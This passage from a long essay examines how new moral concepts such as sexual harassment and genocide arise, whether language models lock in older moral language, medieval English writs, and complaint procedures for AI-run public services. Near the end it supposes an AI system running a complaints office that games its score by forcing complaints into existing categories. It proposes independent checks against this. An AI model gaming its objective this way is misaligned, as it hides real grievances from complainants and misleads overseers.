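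The weakness of this design is that researchers would have to build the wrong out of ideas they already have, which the model probably has too. A more realistic test would be to train a model only on text from before 1974 and give it the testimony from the Ithaca speak-out. But that model would have less text to learn from, so it might fail simply because it was less capable. Harassment is also a concept that people came to accept, and a fair test should include proposed concepts that people considered and rejected. Both designs test only whether a model can notice or accept a new concept when people describe the wrong to it, not whether it could originate one.

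### Whether models fix older moral language in place

Even a model that groups such complaints correctly has to describe them in language it has learned. Bender, Gebru and colleagues raised this problem in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Social movements change how people talk about injustice, but a model learns from text written before it was trained, and movements that attract little media attention may hardly appear in that text. Systems built on such a model could keep older and less inclusive language in use, which the paper calls "value-lock". The argument relied partly on the cost of retraining large models often enough to keep up.

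Qiu, He and colleagues proposed a stronger version in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). Models learn people's beliefs from text and repeat them to users. Users absorb those beliefs and write more text, which trains the next model. Over many rounds, this could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones, and reduce the variety of views. Qiu and colleagues simulated the process and also examined real conversations with GPT models, where they found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. These drops fit the hypothesis, but changes in who used the models, or for what, might also have contributed. A fall in the variety of conversations is also different from a failure to take up a new moral concept.

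Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which different models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and suggest that overlapping training text is one cause. An office that consulted three models might therefore get nearly the same opinion from each. People who ask a chatbot to help them write a complaint might also receive a fluent version in familiar terms, much as a lawyer might turn a grievance into a claim for money. The office would then not see whatever was unusual in their own words.

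The obvious reply is that models can be retrained. Developers now replace their models so often that Nunes and colleagues began with Claude 3 Opus and had reached Claude Sonnet 5 by August 2026. Each new model can learn from more recent writing, so the delay that worried Bender and colleagues in 2021 is now much shorter. A model can also use a word that was not in its training data if the complaint defines it. A recent model may well be more up to date than a benefits regulation that nobody has revised for decades or an official who trained long ago.

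Retraining teaches a model a new term only after the term has appeared in a good deal of writing. If a model had finished training in May 1975, about a month after the Ithaca group chose the phrase "sexual harassment", its training data would have contained very few examples of the phrase. A model trained a few years later would have learned it easily, but would still have had to apply the same regulations. New York's officials knew the term in 1995 and still at first refused benefit to a harassment claimant.

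## Whether new moral concepts must form outside official channels

A language model can learn a new moral term from what people write, but somebody has to come up with the term first. Several philosophers and political theorists think people do this in groups they organize themselves, away from official bodies. If new moral concepts can form only in such groups, no redesign of a complaint channel will produce the concepts the channel lacks.

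The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People form a new moral concept by comparing experiences that official categories keep apart.
2. They can do this only in settings that the institution does not structure.
3. Those who benefit from the present arrangement have reason not to understand the new concept, so the institution adopts it only under pressure.
4. Therefore, a formal channel cannot produce the moral concepts it lacks.

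The need to compare experiences is partly a matter of definition, since a concept that covered only one incident would be little more than a name for that incident. Apart from that, the premises are empirical claims about how people and institutions behave, and a good counterexample could refute any of them.

The premises don't establish that new moral concepts must form outside official channels. Past cases can show that channels rarely produce such concepts, but not that they never could. The premise about pressure also concerns whether an institution will adopt a concept, not where the concept comes from. An office might be unable to come up with the concept of sexual harassment but accept it as soon as someone explained it, or a perceptive clerk might come up with it and be overruled by her superiors.

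### Clubs and counterpublics

The philosopher Richard Rorty (1990), in *Feminism and Pragmatism*, argued against "universalists", who assume that existing language can state every important moral truth and make it plausible. He thought moral progress often needs more "logical space", a wider range of descriptions that people can take seriously. He took an example from Catharine MacKinnon, in which a court let employers exclude women from jobs as prison guards because women were so susceptible to rape. The court treated this susceptibility as a fact about women, not as the result of conditions that somebody could change. Rorty thought people notice such an assumption only when someone makes its opposite sound plausible.

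A person who objects before there is language for her objection may sound crazy, even to herself. Rorty concluded that nobody, however brave or imaginative, can establish a new description alone. She needs a group of people who use it too, which he called a "club". His examples include feminist separatists, the early Christians in the catacombs and the workingmen who met to discuss Thomas Paine's pamphlets. A club gives its members "semantic authority", roughly the standing to decide what their own words mean. If the club survives, its language may eventually become part of what schools teach.

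In a related argument the same year, the political theorist Nancy Fraser used the term "subaltern counterpublics" for settings where members of subordinated groups work out their own accounts of what they need. She argued that if everyone has to use the same forum, the weaker group can never talk without the stronger group listening. The American women's movement had its own journals, bookshops, conferences and festivals, and women there invented terms such as "sexism" and "date rape". According to *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* (2017), Fraser's idea of several competing publics, rather than one, has since become established in theories of deliberative democracy.

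Fraser also explained how official bodies can keep similar cases apart. Most people once regarded a husband's violence as a private matter, and specialists in family law, social work or psychology dealt with each couple separately. Feminists compared the cases and argued that they had a common cause in the way society treated women. Fraser wanted such groups, which she called counterpublics, to campaign among the wider public as well as give their members a place to withdraw to. She accepted that some counterpublics are undemocratic or exclude people unfairly.

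The philosopher José Medina gives a further reason why a complaints office is a poor place to develop a concept. In *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* (2013), he distinguishes informants, who answer someone else's questions, from inquirers, who ask their own and interpret the answers. Treating someone as an informant is fine some of the time, but a person who is only ever an informant can supply facts without having any say in what they mean. Most complaint forms put people in this position. The complainant gives a date, a name and a ground of appeal, and an official decides what the answers mean.

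Medina's distinction also helps clarify what it means for an institution to "structure" a setting. Lin Farley's students compared their jobs in a class at Cornell, which was also Carmita Wood's employer. Cornell provided the room, but Farley and the students chose the questions. So the premise is too strong if it requires the people involved to have no connection with the institution. They probably need control over what they discuss and some assurance that nobody will punish them for it, and an institution could in principle offer both.

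All these examples come from groups that succeeded. Other groups must have compared experiences and found nothing in common, or agreed on a concept that turned out to be mistaken, but they are much less likely to be recorded. The examples support the view that independent groups are good at forming moral concepts, but they can't show how often such groups fail.

### What slavery shows about pressure

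In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson uses the history of slavery to ask how anyone can know that a change in moral belief, such as the rejection of slavery, was a case of learning without assuming that present beliefs are right. She proposes, both there and in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), judging the process that produced the change. People have reason to trust a new moral belief if they reached it by reducing bias or through "experiments in living", in which they try a different arrangement and see how it works.

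Anderson (2015) finds that American abolitionists made little progress with philosophical arguments, including appeals to the Golden Rule, because racism and inequality had biased their audience. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she examines the aftermath of emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Each society experimented with systems of free labour, and she argues that freed people's disputes over the terms were critical in shaping what people understood freedom to mean. She claims more generally that people are more likely to correct a moral bias when everyone affected can help design the experiment and interpret the results.

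British abolitionists built a mass movement and sent Parliament huge numbers of petitions. The historian Christopher Brown doubts that such a movement was inevitable. According to 80,000 Hours's summary of its interview with him, people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and slaves periodically attacked it, but no moral campaign against it lasted or succeeded before the British one of the 1700s. Brown reasons that if abolition had been inevitable, several independent movements should have appeared.

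This history supports the premise about pressure but offers little evidence about missing concepts. Enslaved people did not need a new term to know they were being wronged. By the 1820s, those in British colonies could petition magistrates about abuse, lack of food or the break-up of their families. Magistrates would have understood a petitioner who objected to being enslaved, but she could not have won, because the law that gave her these protections also made her someone's property.

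Slavery is also an extreme case, because so much money depended on it. Officials may need little persuading when they have less to lose by adopting a concept. New York City's human rights commission, for instance, took up sexual harassment before most courts did.

Pressure can also establish terrible ideas. Rorty acknowledged that the Nazis, like the early Christians, brought new ways of speaking into use, and that under them people could describe the destruction of minorities as moral purification. His account of how new language spreads does not distinguish good concepts from bad ones. Anderson's test is better at this, because the people the Nazis persecuted had no part in forming or judging the idea.

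### Whether people make moral concepts or discover them

Could a government inquiry into women's working lives in 1970, with unlimited time and honest staff, have found sexual harassment? The answer depends partly on whether such wrongs exist before anyone has a concept of them.

Moral realists hold that facts independent of anyone's opinion make moral judgements true. They can say that the wrong already existed and that a sufficiently careful inquiry could have discovered it, even though prejudice prevented people from seeing it. Rorty rejected this picture. He thought that women in the feminist movement were creating an identity and a language, not describing more accurately something that had always existed. If he was right, no inquiry could have discovered that identity and language before they were created.

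Rorty's position creates a problem for anyone seeking a remedy. Diane Williams's supervisor dismissed her in 1972, three years before the Ithaca group chose the phrase "sexual harassment". If campaigners created the wrong when they created the concept, the supervisor could say that he had done nothing wrong at the time. Rorty saw a similar difficulty and answered that past oppression was wrong mostly because it suppressed what women could have become, but it is hard to justify an award of back pay on that basis.

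The British philosopher Sabina Lovibond, one of the realists Rorty was arguing with, thought feminism was committed to removing distortions in how people see the world. Her reply, *Feminism and pragmatism* (2010), questioned his claim that pragmatism suits feminists better. *Replies to Richard Rorty's 'Feminism and Pragmatism'* raises a similar doubt. Critics called feminist demands irrational, and Rorty offered feminists a good defence of being irrational, but they might have preferred to show that the charge was false.

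Rorty and moral realists disagree less than they seem to. In a footnote, Rorty concedes that true sentences are always true, so slavery was wrong even when everyone would have thought it crazy to say so. But he denies that the truth of a moral claim explains why people come to accept it. A realist who runs an inquiry could agree with him and conclude that she shouldn't wait for the truth to emerge by itself.

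Congdon (2023), in *Moral Articulation*, takes up the same question about terms such as "genocide", "racism" and "hate speech". He examines how people "bring previously inchoate, unprecedented, or marginalized forms of moral experience to expression" (quoted in Gehrman, *Moral Articulation, Practical Reason, and the Problem of Progress*). On his account, people can feel that something is wrong before they have words for it, and the feeling gives them something to be right or wrong about. But finding the words also changes the thing they describe. Congdon argues that we can accept this without giving up moral truth or knowledge.

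This seems the most plausible account of what happened at Ithaca, where naming the wrong helped women to see separate incidents as parts of one practice. An inquiry in 1970 could have recorded the women's feelings, the incidents and the resignations. It would have had more trouble recording that these belonged together, because the women had not yet decided that they did. An inquiry might still have helped by bringing the women together to discuss what they had in common, but then it would have worked more like Farley's class than like a complaints office.

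### The word "genocide"

The history of "genocide" is harder to reconcile with the argument, because the concept passed from one man's book into international law in four years without a mass movement behind it. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish-Jewish lawyer who had fled to the United States, introduced the word in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). He spent much of the following years lobbying diplomats, and the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention in December 1948.

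Lemkin compared orders that official categories kept apart. In one country after another, the occupying governments had issued separate orders on food rations, schools, languages, property and marriage. He collected these laws and decrees and reprinted many of them in his book. He saw them together as parts of a coordinated plan to destroy whole peoples. But he worked largely at a desk from governments' own documents, not by meeting other victims to share experiences. He had also been a public prosecutor in Warsaw, and he advised the American government during the war.

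So this case is fairly consistent with the first premise but seems to weaken the second. One trained person with access to official records can sometimes do what Rorty thought only a club could do. But Lemkin, a Jewish refugee who lost dozens of relatives in the Holocaust, was hardly a detached official, and no government department had asked him to look for a new crime.

The four years are also misleading, because Lemkin had already proposed two new international crimes to a conference of criminal lawyers in Madrid in 1933. They were "barbarity", meaning attacks on people because of the group they belonged to, and "vandalism", meaning the destruction of a group's culture. The conference did not adopt them. In 1945, the prosecutors at Nuremberg used "genocide" in their indictment of the leading Nazis, but the judges left it out of their judgment the following year. The idea became a treaty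 fifteen years after Madrid, and in that time the Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews. Governments did act under pressure, though they had not needed marches to persuade them.

UN member states also narrowed the concept of genocide before accepting it. A 1946 General Assembly resolution described genocide as a crime against "racial, religious, political and other groups", but the Convention protects only national, ethnical, racial and religious groups. The Soviet Union was prominent among the states that objected to including political groups. Delegates also deleted a draft article on cultural genocide, which would have covered acts such as banning a group's language or destroying its libraries. Several states with colonies or large indigenous populations opposed that article. The Convention does forbid forcibly transferring children from one group to another, which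 is usually regarded as the only part of cultural genocide to survive.

Lemkin had considered the destruction of a people's culture central to the crime. He got his treaty quickly, probably in part because the drafters removed provisions that powerful governments feared others might use against them. The omissions still matter. In 2018, the tribunal for Cambodia convicted two former Khmer Rouge leaders of genocide for the regime's treatment of ethnic minorities. The regime had killed far more members of the Khmer majority, many of them as supposed political enemies, but the tribunal treated those killings as crimes against humanity.

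The General Assembly probably acted quickly in large part because it was not a complaint channel. No survivor could have filed a claim there. Its members were free to write a new category into law, whereas Judge Richey had to fit Williams's claim into an existing statute. The drawback was that the governments choosing the definition could exclude their own conduct from it.

### Online communities in Taiwan

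People can now compare experiences without meeting. Chen, Chang and colleagues studied how LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan find and use concepts on social media in *Surfacing and Applying Meaning* (2026). They interviewed ten people aged 21 to 24, then held design workshops with eight participants and evaluation workshops with eleven. Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage in 2019, but many people there remain hostile to it, and some identities are still little known.

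One woman had noticed her feelings for female classmates in primary school but had no words for them until she found lesbian communities online. An asexual participant found hardly any supportive comments outside their own circle, and had to explain a good deal before close friends understood which remarks were hurtful. Some participants had given up on persuading opponents. One said that confronting misogynists directly was a waste of energy, so she replied to hostile posts to pass on knowledge to people who already shared her views, which is close to what Rorty meant by a club.

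Most of these people found existing terms rather than inventing new ones. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research by Taylor and Bruckman on a Reddit forum for bisexual people, whose members developed terms, jokes and stories together, which is closer to forming a concept. But naming an identity doesn't always name a wrong. Someone who learns the word "asexual" can explain herself better, and may then notice that people treat her unfairly, but she has not yet said what the unfairness consists of. The study was small, and the first author found most interviewees through personal connections, so it can't show how common these experiences are.

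Social media sites aren't free of institutional control either, because a company decides which posts each user sees. Participants described supportive replies that were buried or missing, and the researchers cite work suggesting that heavily personalised feeds can stop people from comparing their experiences. Such feeds could isolate people with the same grievance, much as an office does when it handles every complaint separately.

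### Concepts that a machine proposes

Chen and colleagues also built a chatbot, Queerbot, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a library of books, articles and personal accounts that included material from participants. Users could paste in a hurtful post and ask for support, background or help with a reply. In one conversation about an unpleasant encounter, Queerbot introduced the word "misogyny", which the participant had not used. The participant said this was like receiving a topic to explore and helped them reflect on their own position.

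This is useful to someone whose experience already has a name that she doesn't know. It isn't an example of a machine creating a moral concept, because "misogyny" already had an established meaning. To create one, an AI system would have to draw a moral distinction that existing terms do not draw, and people would have to recognise a real wrong in it and go on using the concept without being prompted. Nothing in the Taiwan study meets that standard, and Chen and colleagues did not set out to test it.

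A language model might still help form a new moral concept by reporting that forty people in different offices seem to be describing the same thing. A realist could say that the model had discovered a wrong. Rorty would presumably say that it had offered a description, which would become a moral concept only if people adopted it. Either way, the forty people would need to see the report and be able to correct it. If the model reported only to the complaints office, they would remain informants in Medina's sense, and that office would decide what their experiences had in common.

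A fluent system could also produce too many concepts, including plausible names for wrongs that nobody has suffered. Chen and colleagues warn that a chatbot like theirs may invent theories or sources and present them in a reassuring tone, which people in distress may find hard to detect. Their participants wanted the community to control the material the chatbot used. One pointed out that someone still unsure of their identity could not realistically be expected to check its claims.

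### Originating a concept and admitting one

Formal channels can admit new moral concepts. American courts recognised sexual harassment by extending discrimination law to cover it. Rorty mentions another case, from Canada in the 1920s, in which feminists argued that the "persons" eligible to become senators included women. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed because the word had never had that meaning, but the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London later ruled in the women's favour. In both countries, judges first rejected and later accepted much the same argument.

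Official channels may be able to originate new moral concepts, though they seem unlikely to. Neither the concept of sexual harassment nor that of genocide began with a complaints office noticing a pattern in its own files. An office that hears people one at a time, asks all the questions and never compares the answers is very unlikely to notice one. But that is a result of how the office works, and Lemkin's use of official decrees suggests that someone with the files and a reason to compare them could do better. For people with a grievance, where the concept comes from may matter less than what happens once it exists, since having a name for the wrong did not win Wood her appeal.

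## How a fixed list of claims can be opened

After people name a wrong, someone still has to get it onto the list of claims a formal channel accepts. English lawyers worked on this problem for some six hundred years, because until the nineteenth century the king's courts heard only certain kinds of claim. People found several ways to get new kinds heard.

### The writ system

To sue in the king's courts, a person first had to buy a writ, a royal order that started the case. The clerks of the Chancery, the king's secretariat, issued writs in standard wordings, each for one kind of claim. Under a writ of debt, the sheriff had to make the defendant pay a named sum or come to court and explain why not. Under a writ of trespass, the defendant had to answer for a violent wrong, such as a beating.

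The legal historian Maitland (1909) explains in *The Forms of Action at Common Law* that a plaintiff had to choose a form of action at the start, rather than describe what had happened in his own words, and could not change it later. The form also determined how the court would summon the defendant, how it would try the case and what it could do to the loser. A plaintiff who chose badly could lose a good case. If no form fitted, he might conclude that "where there is no remedy there is no wrong". About 72 forms still existed in 1830.

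Nobody had designed the list to cover every wrong. When the king's court began, people could also sue in courts run by lords, counties and the Church. But from about the reign of Edward I (1272–1307), someone without a remedy in the royal courts usually had none anywhere.

In the early thirteenth century, the Chancery still invented writs freely. A farmer who leased land for a fixed number of years could at first sue only the landlord who had granted the lease. If the landlord sold the land and the buyer threw the farmer out, the farmer could get money from the landlord but not the land. In about 1237 the chief justice, William Raleigh, devised a writ that let the farmer recover the land from the buyer. Maitland points out that nobody passed a law or meant to create a new right. Yet the farmer could now enforce the lease, which had been only a promise between him and the landlord, against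 a buyer who had promised him nothing.

New writs also drew land disputes away from the lords' own courts, and the lords resisted some of them. In 1258, the barons forced a programme of reform, the Provisions of Oxford, on Henry III. The text published by the Ames Foundation, a legal history body at Harvard, bars the chancellor from sealing anything beyond routine documents "merely by the king's will" without the advice of the king's council.

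The Provisions do not give a reason for this limit. Writing about the next reign, Maitland explains that people had learnt that a power to invent remedies is a power to create rights and duties, and did not want the chancellor or the judges to hold it. The barons may well have thought the same, though they also had their courts to protect. They did not oppose new remedies in general. In a petition that year they asked for one themselves, by writ or other means, to stop childless widows from selling dowry land that should have gone back to the family that gave it.

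The Provisions also ordered four knights in each county to hear "all complaints touching any wrongs and injuries" committed by sheriffs, bailiffs or anyone else. The knights had to write the complaints down for the chief justice to settle on his next visit. The text does not require complainants to buy a writ. So the barons restricted who could add to the list of claims, but also set up a record of complaints that did not depend on it. Louis IX of France, whom both sides had asked to arbitrate, annulled the Provisions in 1264.

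### The "like case" clause

By 1285, people were leaving the Chancery without a writ because none exactly fitted their cases, even when accepted legal principles covered them. A clause in the Statute of Westminster II required the clerks to agree on a new writ when a case was similar to one that already had a writ, came under the same law, and needed the same remedy. If they could not agree, they had to write the case down and refer it to the next parliament, where legal experts would approve a writ.

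Historians disagree about how much the clause achieved. People later complained that the Chancery had made little use of it. Maitland doubts that Parliament intended to give the clerks much freedom, since the clause covered only cases under existing law. He allows one large exception for "actions on the case", a flexible kind of claim from which much of modern contract and negligence law descends, because lawyers came to treat the clause as the authority for them. Other historians have questioned this exception, since the theory that the clause authorized these actions seems to have become current only in the sixteenth century, when they had been common for well over a hundred years.

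### Swords, bows and a barrel of wine

Actions on the case grew out of trespass, which at first required the plaintiff to allege that the defendant had used force and broken the king's peace. In *Rattlesdene v. Gruneston* (1317), which the Ames Foundation prints in translation, Simon of Rattlesdene had bought a large barrel of wine from Richard of Gruneston and left it with him. Simon claimed that Richard and his wife Mary, "with force and arms, to wit, swords and bows and arrows", had drawn off much of the wine and topped up the barrel with salt water.

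Richard's lawyer objected that the allegation of force made no sense. The objection seems to have failed, because the couple then pleaded not guilty. It is very unlikely that anyone attacked a barrel of wine with a bow and arrows. Simon's real complaint was that the seller had spoiled goods left in his care. Trespass did not cover that, so his side added the weapons.

This fiction got Simon a hearing, but it exposed a dishonest wine seller to a punishment meant for violent men, because courts fined and imprisoned people who lost a trespass case. It also put false claims of violence in the court rolls, so anyone who used them to count armed attacks would have got too high a figure.

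Judges gradually accepted such claims even when they didn't mention weapons. In 1348, a Yorkshireman complained that he had lost his mare because a ferryman on the Humber overloaded the boat. The ferryman's lawyer argued that this was a broken agreement and belonged under a different form. The judge replied that overloading the boat seemed to be a trespass, and the mare's owner won 40 shillings.

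Maitland (1910), in *Select English Writs*, sets out the resulting wordings. The writ of trespass has a fixed phrase about force and arms, while the writ "on the case" has a gap where the clerk wrote out whatever the plaintiff was complaining about. In one example, a man drove piles into a waterway and sank a ship carrying malt. In another, a man undertook to cure a patient's injured right eye and treated it so carelessly that the patient lost sight in it. This residual category worked better than most "other" boxes because it took the complaint to a judge who could award money.

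The judges decided what the category covered. In 1367, a man complained that a miller had taken a share of his corn although he had the right to grind it free. His writ described these special facts, and the judges threw out his claim because they held that he should have used the ordinary writ of trespass. Bereford, a chief justice earlier in the century, had said that courts ought to "maintain ancient writs wherever they can be maintained".

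Progress was slow. According to the Ames Foundation's lecture outline *Tort and Contract*, the action on the case had developed out of trespass by about 1370. It had replaced the old claim for breach of a formal agreement by about 1500, and the old claims for debts and for goods that someone refused to return by about 1600.

A plaintiff claiming goods used another fiction. He said that he had accidentally lost his property and that the defendant had found it. In Maitland's example, the lost property is twenty tables and twenty chairs.

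Parliament abolished the forms of action in stages between 1832 and 1875. Afterwards, plaintiffs could describe their claims in their own or their lawyers' words. But the law still sorted claims into kinds, and Maitland said of the old forms that "they still rule us from their graves". The change affected how people could word their claims more than which claims judges would recognise.

### A court of conscience

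People whom the ordinary courts failed could also petition the chancellor, and by the fourteenth century the Chancery was becoming a court itself. Its rules became known as equity.

The Earl of Oxford's case of 1615 is the classic statement of why such a court was needed. A statute of 1571 barred colleges from disposing of land except on limited leases. Magdalene College, Cambridge, sold some London land to Queen Elizabeth I, who passed it on to a merchant. Everyone involved assumed that a sale to the Queen was exempt. The Earl of Oxford bought the land in 1580 and built 130 houses on it. Years later, the head of the college relied on the statute to lease part of it to somebody else, and the common-law judges agreed that the original sale was void.

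The Earl's heir went to Chancery, where the Lord Chancellor, Lord Ellesmere, forbade anyone to enforce the judgment. He explained that people's actions vary too much for any general law to suit all of them. He objected that taking the land and houses under the judgment would be against good conscience, but did not claim that the other judges had misread the statute. The two courts quarrelled over this, and James I decided in favour of Chancery.

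Chancery could therefore set aside a legally correct result. But this depended on the chancellor seeing the harshness himself, which was easy enough in a case involving 130 houses. Later chancellors followed their predecessors' decisions more and more closely, until equity had a fixed body of rules much like the common law it had been correcting.

### What each device admits

These cases and the American ones about harassment and asylum show six ways to admit a claim that the list does not name. An "open-textured" term, such as "good cause", is one whose limits later decisions have to settle.

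| Device | What it can admit | How fast | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension by analogy | A wrong that resembles one already on the list | Years, since other judges have to follow | Judges, or clerks under the 1285 clause |
| Fiction | A wrong that claimants can disguise as a listed one | At once for one claimant, but the disguise may last for centuries | The judges who agree not to question it |
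| Residual category | A wrong described in the claimant's own words, if it did a kind of harm the court recognises | Decades | Judges |
| Open-textured term | Whatever a generous reader thinks it covers | Quickly, though the next reader can reverse it | Whoever interprets it |
| Second forum | A result that is correct but too harsh | Case by case | An official outside the ordinary courts |
| Authority that may add | Anything, including a wrong unlike any before it | At its next meeting, or never | A council or legislature |

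An AI-administered government whose objective consists of measured quantities would lack some of these devices unless its designers added them, because analogies and open-textured terms depend on wording that can be interpreted. The imaginary placement service scored jobs by pay, hours and travel, and no lawyer could argue for a generous reading of "minus 2 for every hour worked". To let the objective develop through interpretation, designers would have to state part of it in words, such as "decent work", and appoint someone to decide what those words cover.

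A fiction would still be possible, but risky. An adviser who knew about the supervisor who groped staff could record the journey to that job as 120 minutes longer than it was, which would take 60 points off the job's score and steer people elsewhere. A routine check against a map would expose the false entry, and until then the records would show a transport problem. English legal fictions survived because every lawyer knew what they stood for and the judges agreed not to question them. Here, somebody would have to instruct the placement system to accept the false journey time, and a person with the power to do that could probably add the missing category instead.

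The designers could also create an equivalent of Chancery, a panel with the power to suspend decisions that the system made correctly by its own rules. They would have to expect the panel to become more rigid over time.

### Principles that grow by interpretation

Some AI systems already work from principles stated in words. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, developers write a list of principles and train a language model to prefer answers that follow them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's account of judging, in which a judge looks for interpretations that fit past decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light.

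Caputo proposes ranking the principles, so that broad ones such as justice guide the use of narrower ones. He would add decided cases to show what each principle means in practice. Members of the public would deliberate about example cases, many of them written by a language model, and their decisions would guide the system.

Given a principle against discrimination and the earlier cases about mothers and stewardesses, a system like this might reasonably extend the principle to a supervisor's sexual demands, as Judge Richey did in 1976. Asking people about cases also has an advantage over asking about principles, because people can often tell that a situation is wrong before they can say what rule it breaks.

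Caputo identifies two weaknesses in the present method. Models tend to repeat the most common view in their training text, and when Anthropic invited the public to help write a set of principles, it kept the ones that a majority supported. Both weaknesses matter for new moral concepts, which usually start with a few people. Caputo proposes adding "meta-principles" that specify when a model should protect a minority against the majority, though he says it is not clear how to build these into a model. Even if they were built in, the model would first have to recognise that a minority had a claim.

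The other weakness is vagueness. Researchers who trained a model to do what was "good for humanity" admitted that its interpretation of the phrase would depend on culture, language and era, which is again the problem of value-lock.

Dworkin's method also assumes that the right answer is already present in the community's principles and can be worked out from them. That suits a claim like Williams's better than one like Lemkin's, since Lemkin wanted the law to recognize a new crime. A language model writing the example cases would probably describe the kinds of trouble that people already write about, so complaints that an office has failed to classify would make better examples. Caputo calls for experiments to find out which of his proposals work.

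### What contestable AI already covers

Researchers use the term "contestable AI" for systems that people can challenge. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that people should have a legal right to contest AI decisions. They modelled it on due process, the principle that a government must give people a fair procedure before taking something from them. The European Union's data protection law already lets people contest some fully automated decisions and have a human intervene.

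A right like this would help a driver with a mistaken parking fine, or a student whose exam board used the wrong data. But it begins with a decision about one person, so it would affect the objective only if the reviewer had power over it. Kaminski and Urban distinguish rights based on precise rules from those based on broad standards. Broad standards leave more room for an unfamiliar argument, but the outcome then depends heavily on who hears it.

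Kars Alfrink and colleagues went further in *Contestable AI by Design*. They wanted explanations and human review of individual decisions, but also tools that let outsiders scrutinise a system and development methods that bring disagreement into its design. People can then dispute the system's objective while developers are still choosing it. But someone cannot raise a wrong that has no name yet, and she may find the words only after living under the finished system for some years, so she also needs a way to reopen the design.

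### A procedure for complaints that fit no category

Such a procedure could have five steps:

1. The office logs every complaint that fits no category, in the complainant's own words. The complainant decides whether it fits, by ticking a box that says "none of these describes what happened".
2. A team independent of the office groups similar entries, using software to suggest matches. It puts complainants in touch with one another if they agree, and lets them correct the grouping.
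3. The team refers each group to a panel with the power to add a category, and the panel has to answer by a fixed date.
4. If the panel refuses, it publishes the proposed concept and its reasons. People can apply again with new evidence or a better argument.
5. If the panel agrees, the system starts to record the new category. The legislature decides what weight to give it, or whether to make it an absolute limit.

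The 1285 clause contained a rough version of the referral step, since clerks had to write down the cases they could not agree on and refer them upwards. If the later complaints about the Chancery were fair, a power to refer cases is not enough, so the panel here has a deadline. Complainants tick the box themselves because officials and software can both treat an unlisted reason as no reason, as Britain's Consult tool apparently did. Publishing refusals lets people dispute the reasons for them. Williams could answer the reasons for rejecting her claim because the officials and their lawyers had stated them.

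In the placement service, suppose a dozen women at different firms tick the box and describe what their supervisors do. The team notices that their accounts are similar, and the women confirm it. The panel adds a category for sexual conduct by supervisors, and the service starts asking about it when people leave a job. The two jobs that tied at 309 points now have different entries.

Both will still score 309 until the legislature acts. If it forbids the service from sending anyone to such a supervisor, that job drops off the list. Until then, the panel could suspend individual placements, much as Lord Ellesmere suspended a judgment.

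This would not help everyone. If Carmita Wood was too ashamed to write more than "personal", the team would have had little to match with other entries. But if the benefits office chose that word, her own account would at least have stayed on file beside it.

### How thresholds filter out new concepts

A panel can consider only a limited number of proposals, and most ways of choosing them favour large groups. Suppose 10,000 people submit proposals and the panel can consider 20. If each proposal needs majority support, at least 5,001 people must back it.

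Proportional rules require much less. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues, proposes using a language model to write a short list of statements that represents a population's views. Its rule protects any group at least as large as the population divided by the number of places on the list, which here is 10,000 ÷ 20 = 500 people. If 500 people would all rate some statement highly, the rule forbids a list that matches every one of them to a statement they rate lower.

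Suppose 300 people share a new moral concept. They fall short of 500, so the rule guarantees them nothing. They might still get a place if other people liked their statement, but a list that ignored them would also satisfy the rule. The panel would need 34 places for the guarantee to cover a group of 300, and 500 places to cover a group of 20.

This is a reasonable way to summarise what people already think. It is less suitable for choosing which new concepts deserve a hearing, because a concept can apply to many more people than support it. In April 1975, a great many women had experienced sexual harassment, but few people had heard of the concept. Those women could hardly have voted for a statement about it before they recognised that it described their own experience.

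Drawing lots would avoid a sharp cut-off. If the panel filled all 20 places by picking submissions at random, the chance that at least one came from the 300 would be about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). The panel could also fill ten places by the proportional rule and ten by lot. The 300 would then have about a 26% chance at each meeting, and about 70% over four meetings with fresh draws. But large groups would get a weaker guarantee, since with ten proportional places a group needs 1,000 people to be guaranteed one.

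### Objections

The most practical worry is overload. Anyone can tick a box, and a large public service might log hundreds of thousands of unclassified complaints a year. Software like Consult can do the early sorting cheaply, and many of the complaints will belong in an existing category. The panel has less capacity, so it would have to limit the number of groups it heard and publish the queue. Some people with a serious grievance would wait a long time, though at present they may be waiting without any queue to join.

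Some people would also try to misuse the log. Employers who disliked harassment claims could use a language model to write thousands of complaints about an invented wrong, perhaps "reputational cruelty", to get it recorded. The panel should therefore give little weight to the number of complaints alone and hear some of the complainants in person. Drawing lots among groups instead of submissions would help small groups, but it would also reward a campaign that split itself into fifty groups. Identity checks would catch some of this misuse but might frighten off people like Lou, the mailroom clerk whose employer threatened her with a libel suit.

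The office itself may have a stronger motive for manipulation than any outsider. If an AI system runs the complaints office and its score falls with every unclassified complaint, it will score higher by forcing complaints into existing categories. An independent party should therefore do the grouping, and outsiders should also read a random sample of the complaints that the office did classify.

Businesses and officials could fairly object that they need to know the rules before they act, although closed lists can be unpredictable too. The man in the miller case lost because he chose the wrong writ. A new category would usually apply only from the day the legislature gave it a weight, which protects businesses and officials but leaves the original complainants with little. An English case of 1368 suggests a compromise. Thieves had robbed a guest at an inn in Huntingdon, and the innkeeper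 objected that he had been in another county at the time. According to the Ames Foundation's translation, the court held him liable for £15 because the custom of the realm made innkeepers responsible for their guests' goods. But it refused to imprison him, since he had done nothing wrong himself. A panel could similarly order compensation for a wrong that nobody had yet named, without punishing anyone for it.

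The last objection is that people who can invent remedies are making law, and nobody chose them to do it. In Maitland's explanation, opponents of new writs objected on the same ground. Letting the legislature decide how much weight each category carries answers much of this, but deciding what to record is also a political act. Once a government publishes figures for something, people expect it to respond, and some records endanger the people in them. The legislature should therefore also be able to remove a category, provided it has to give its reasons in public.

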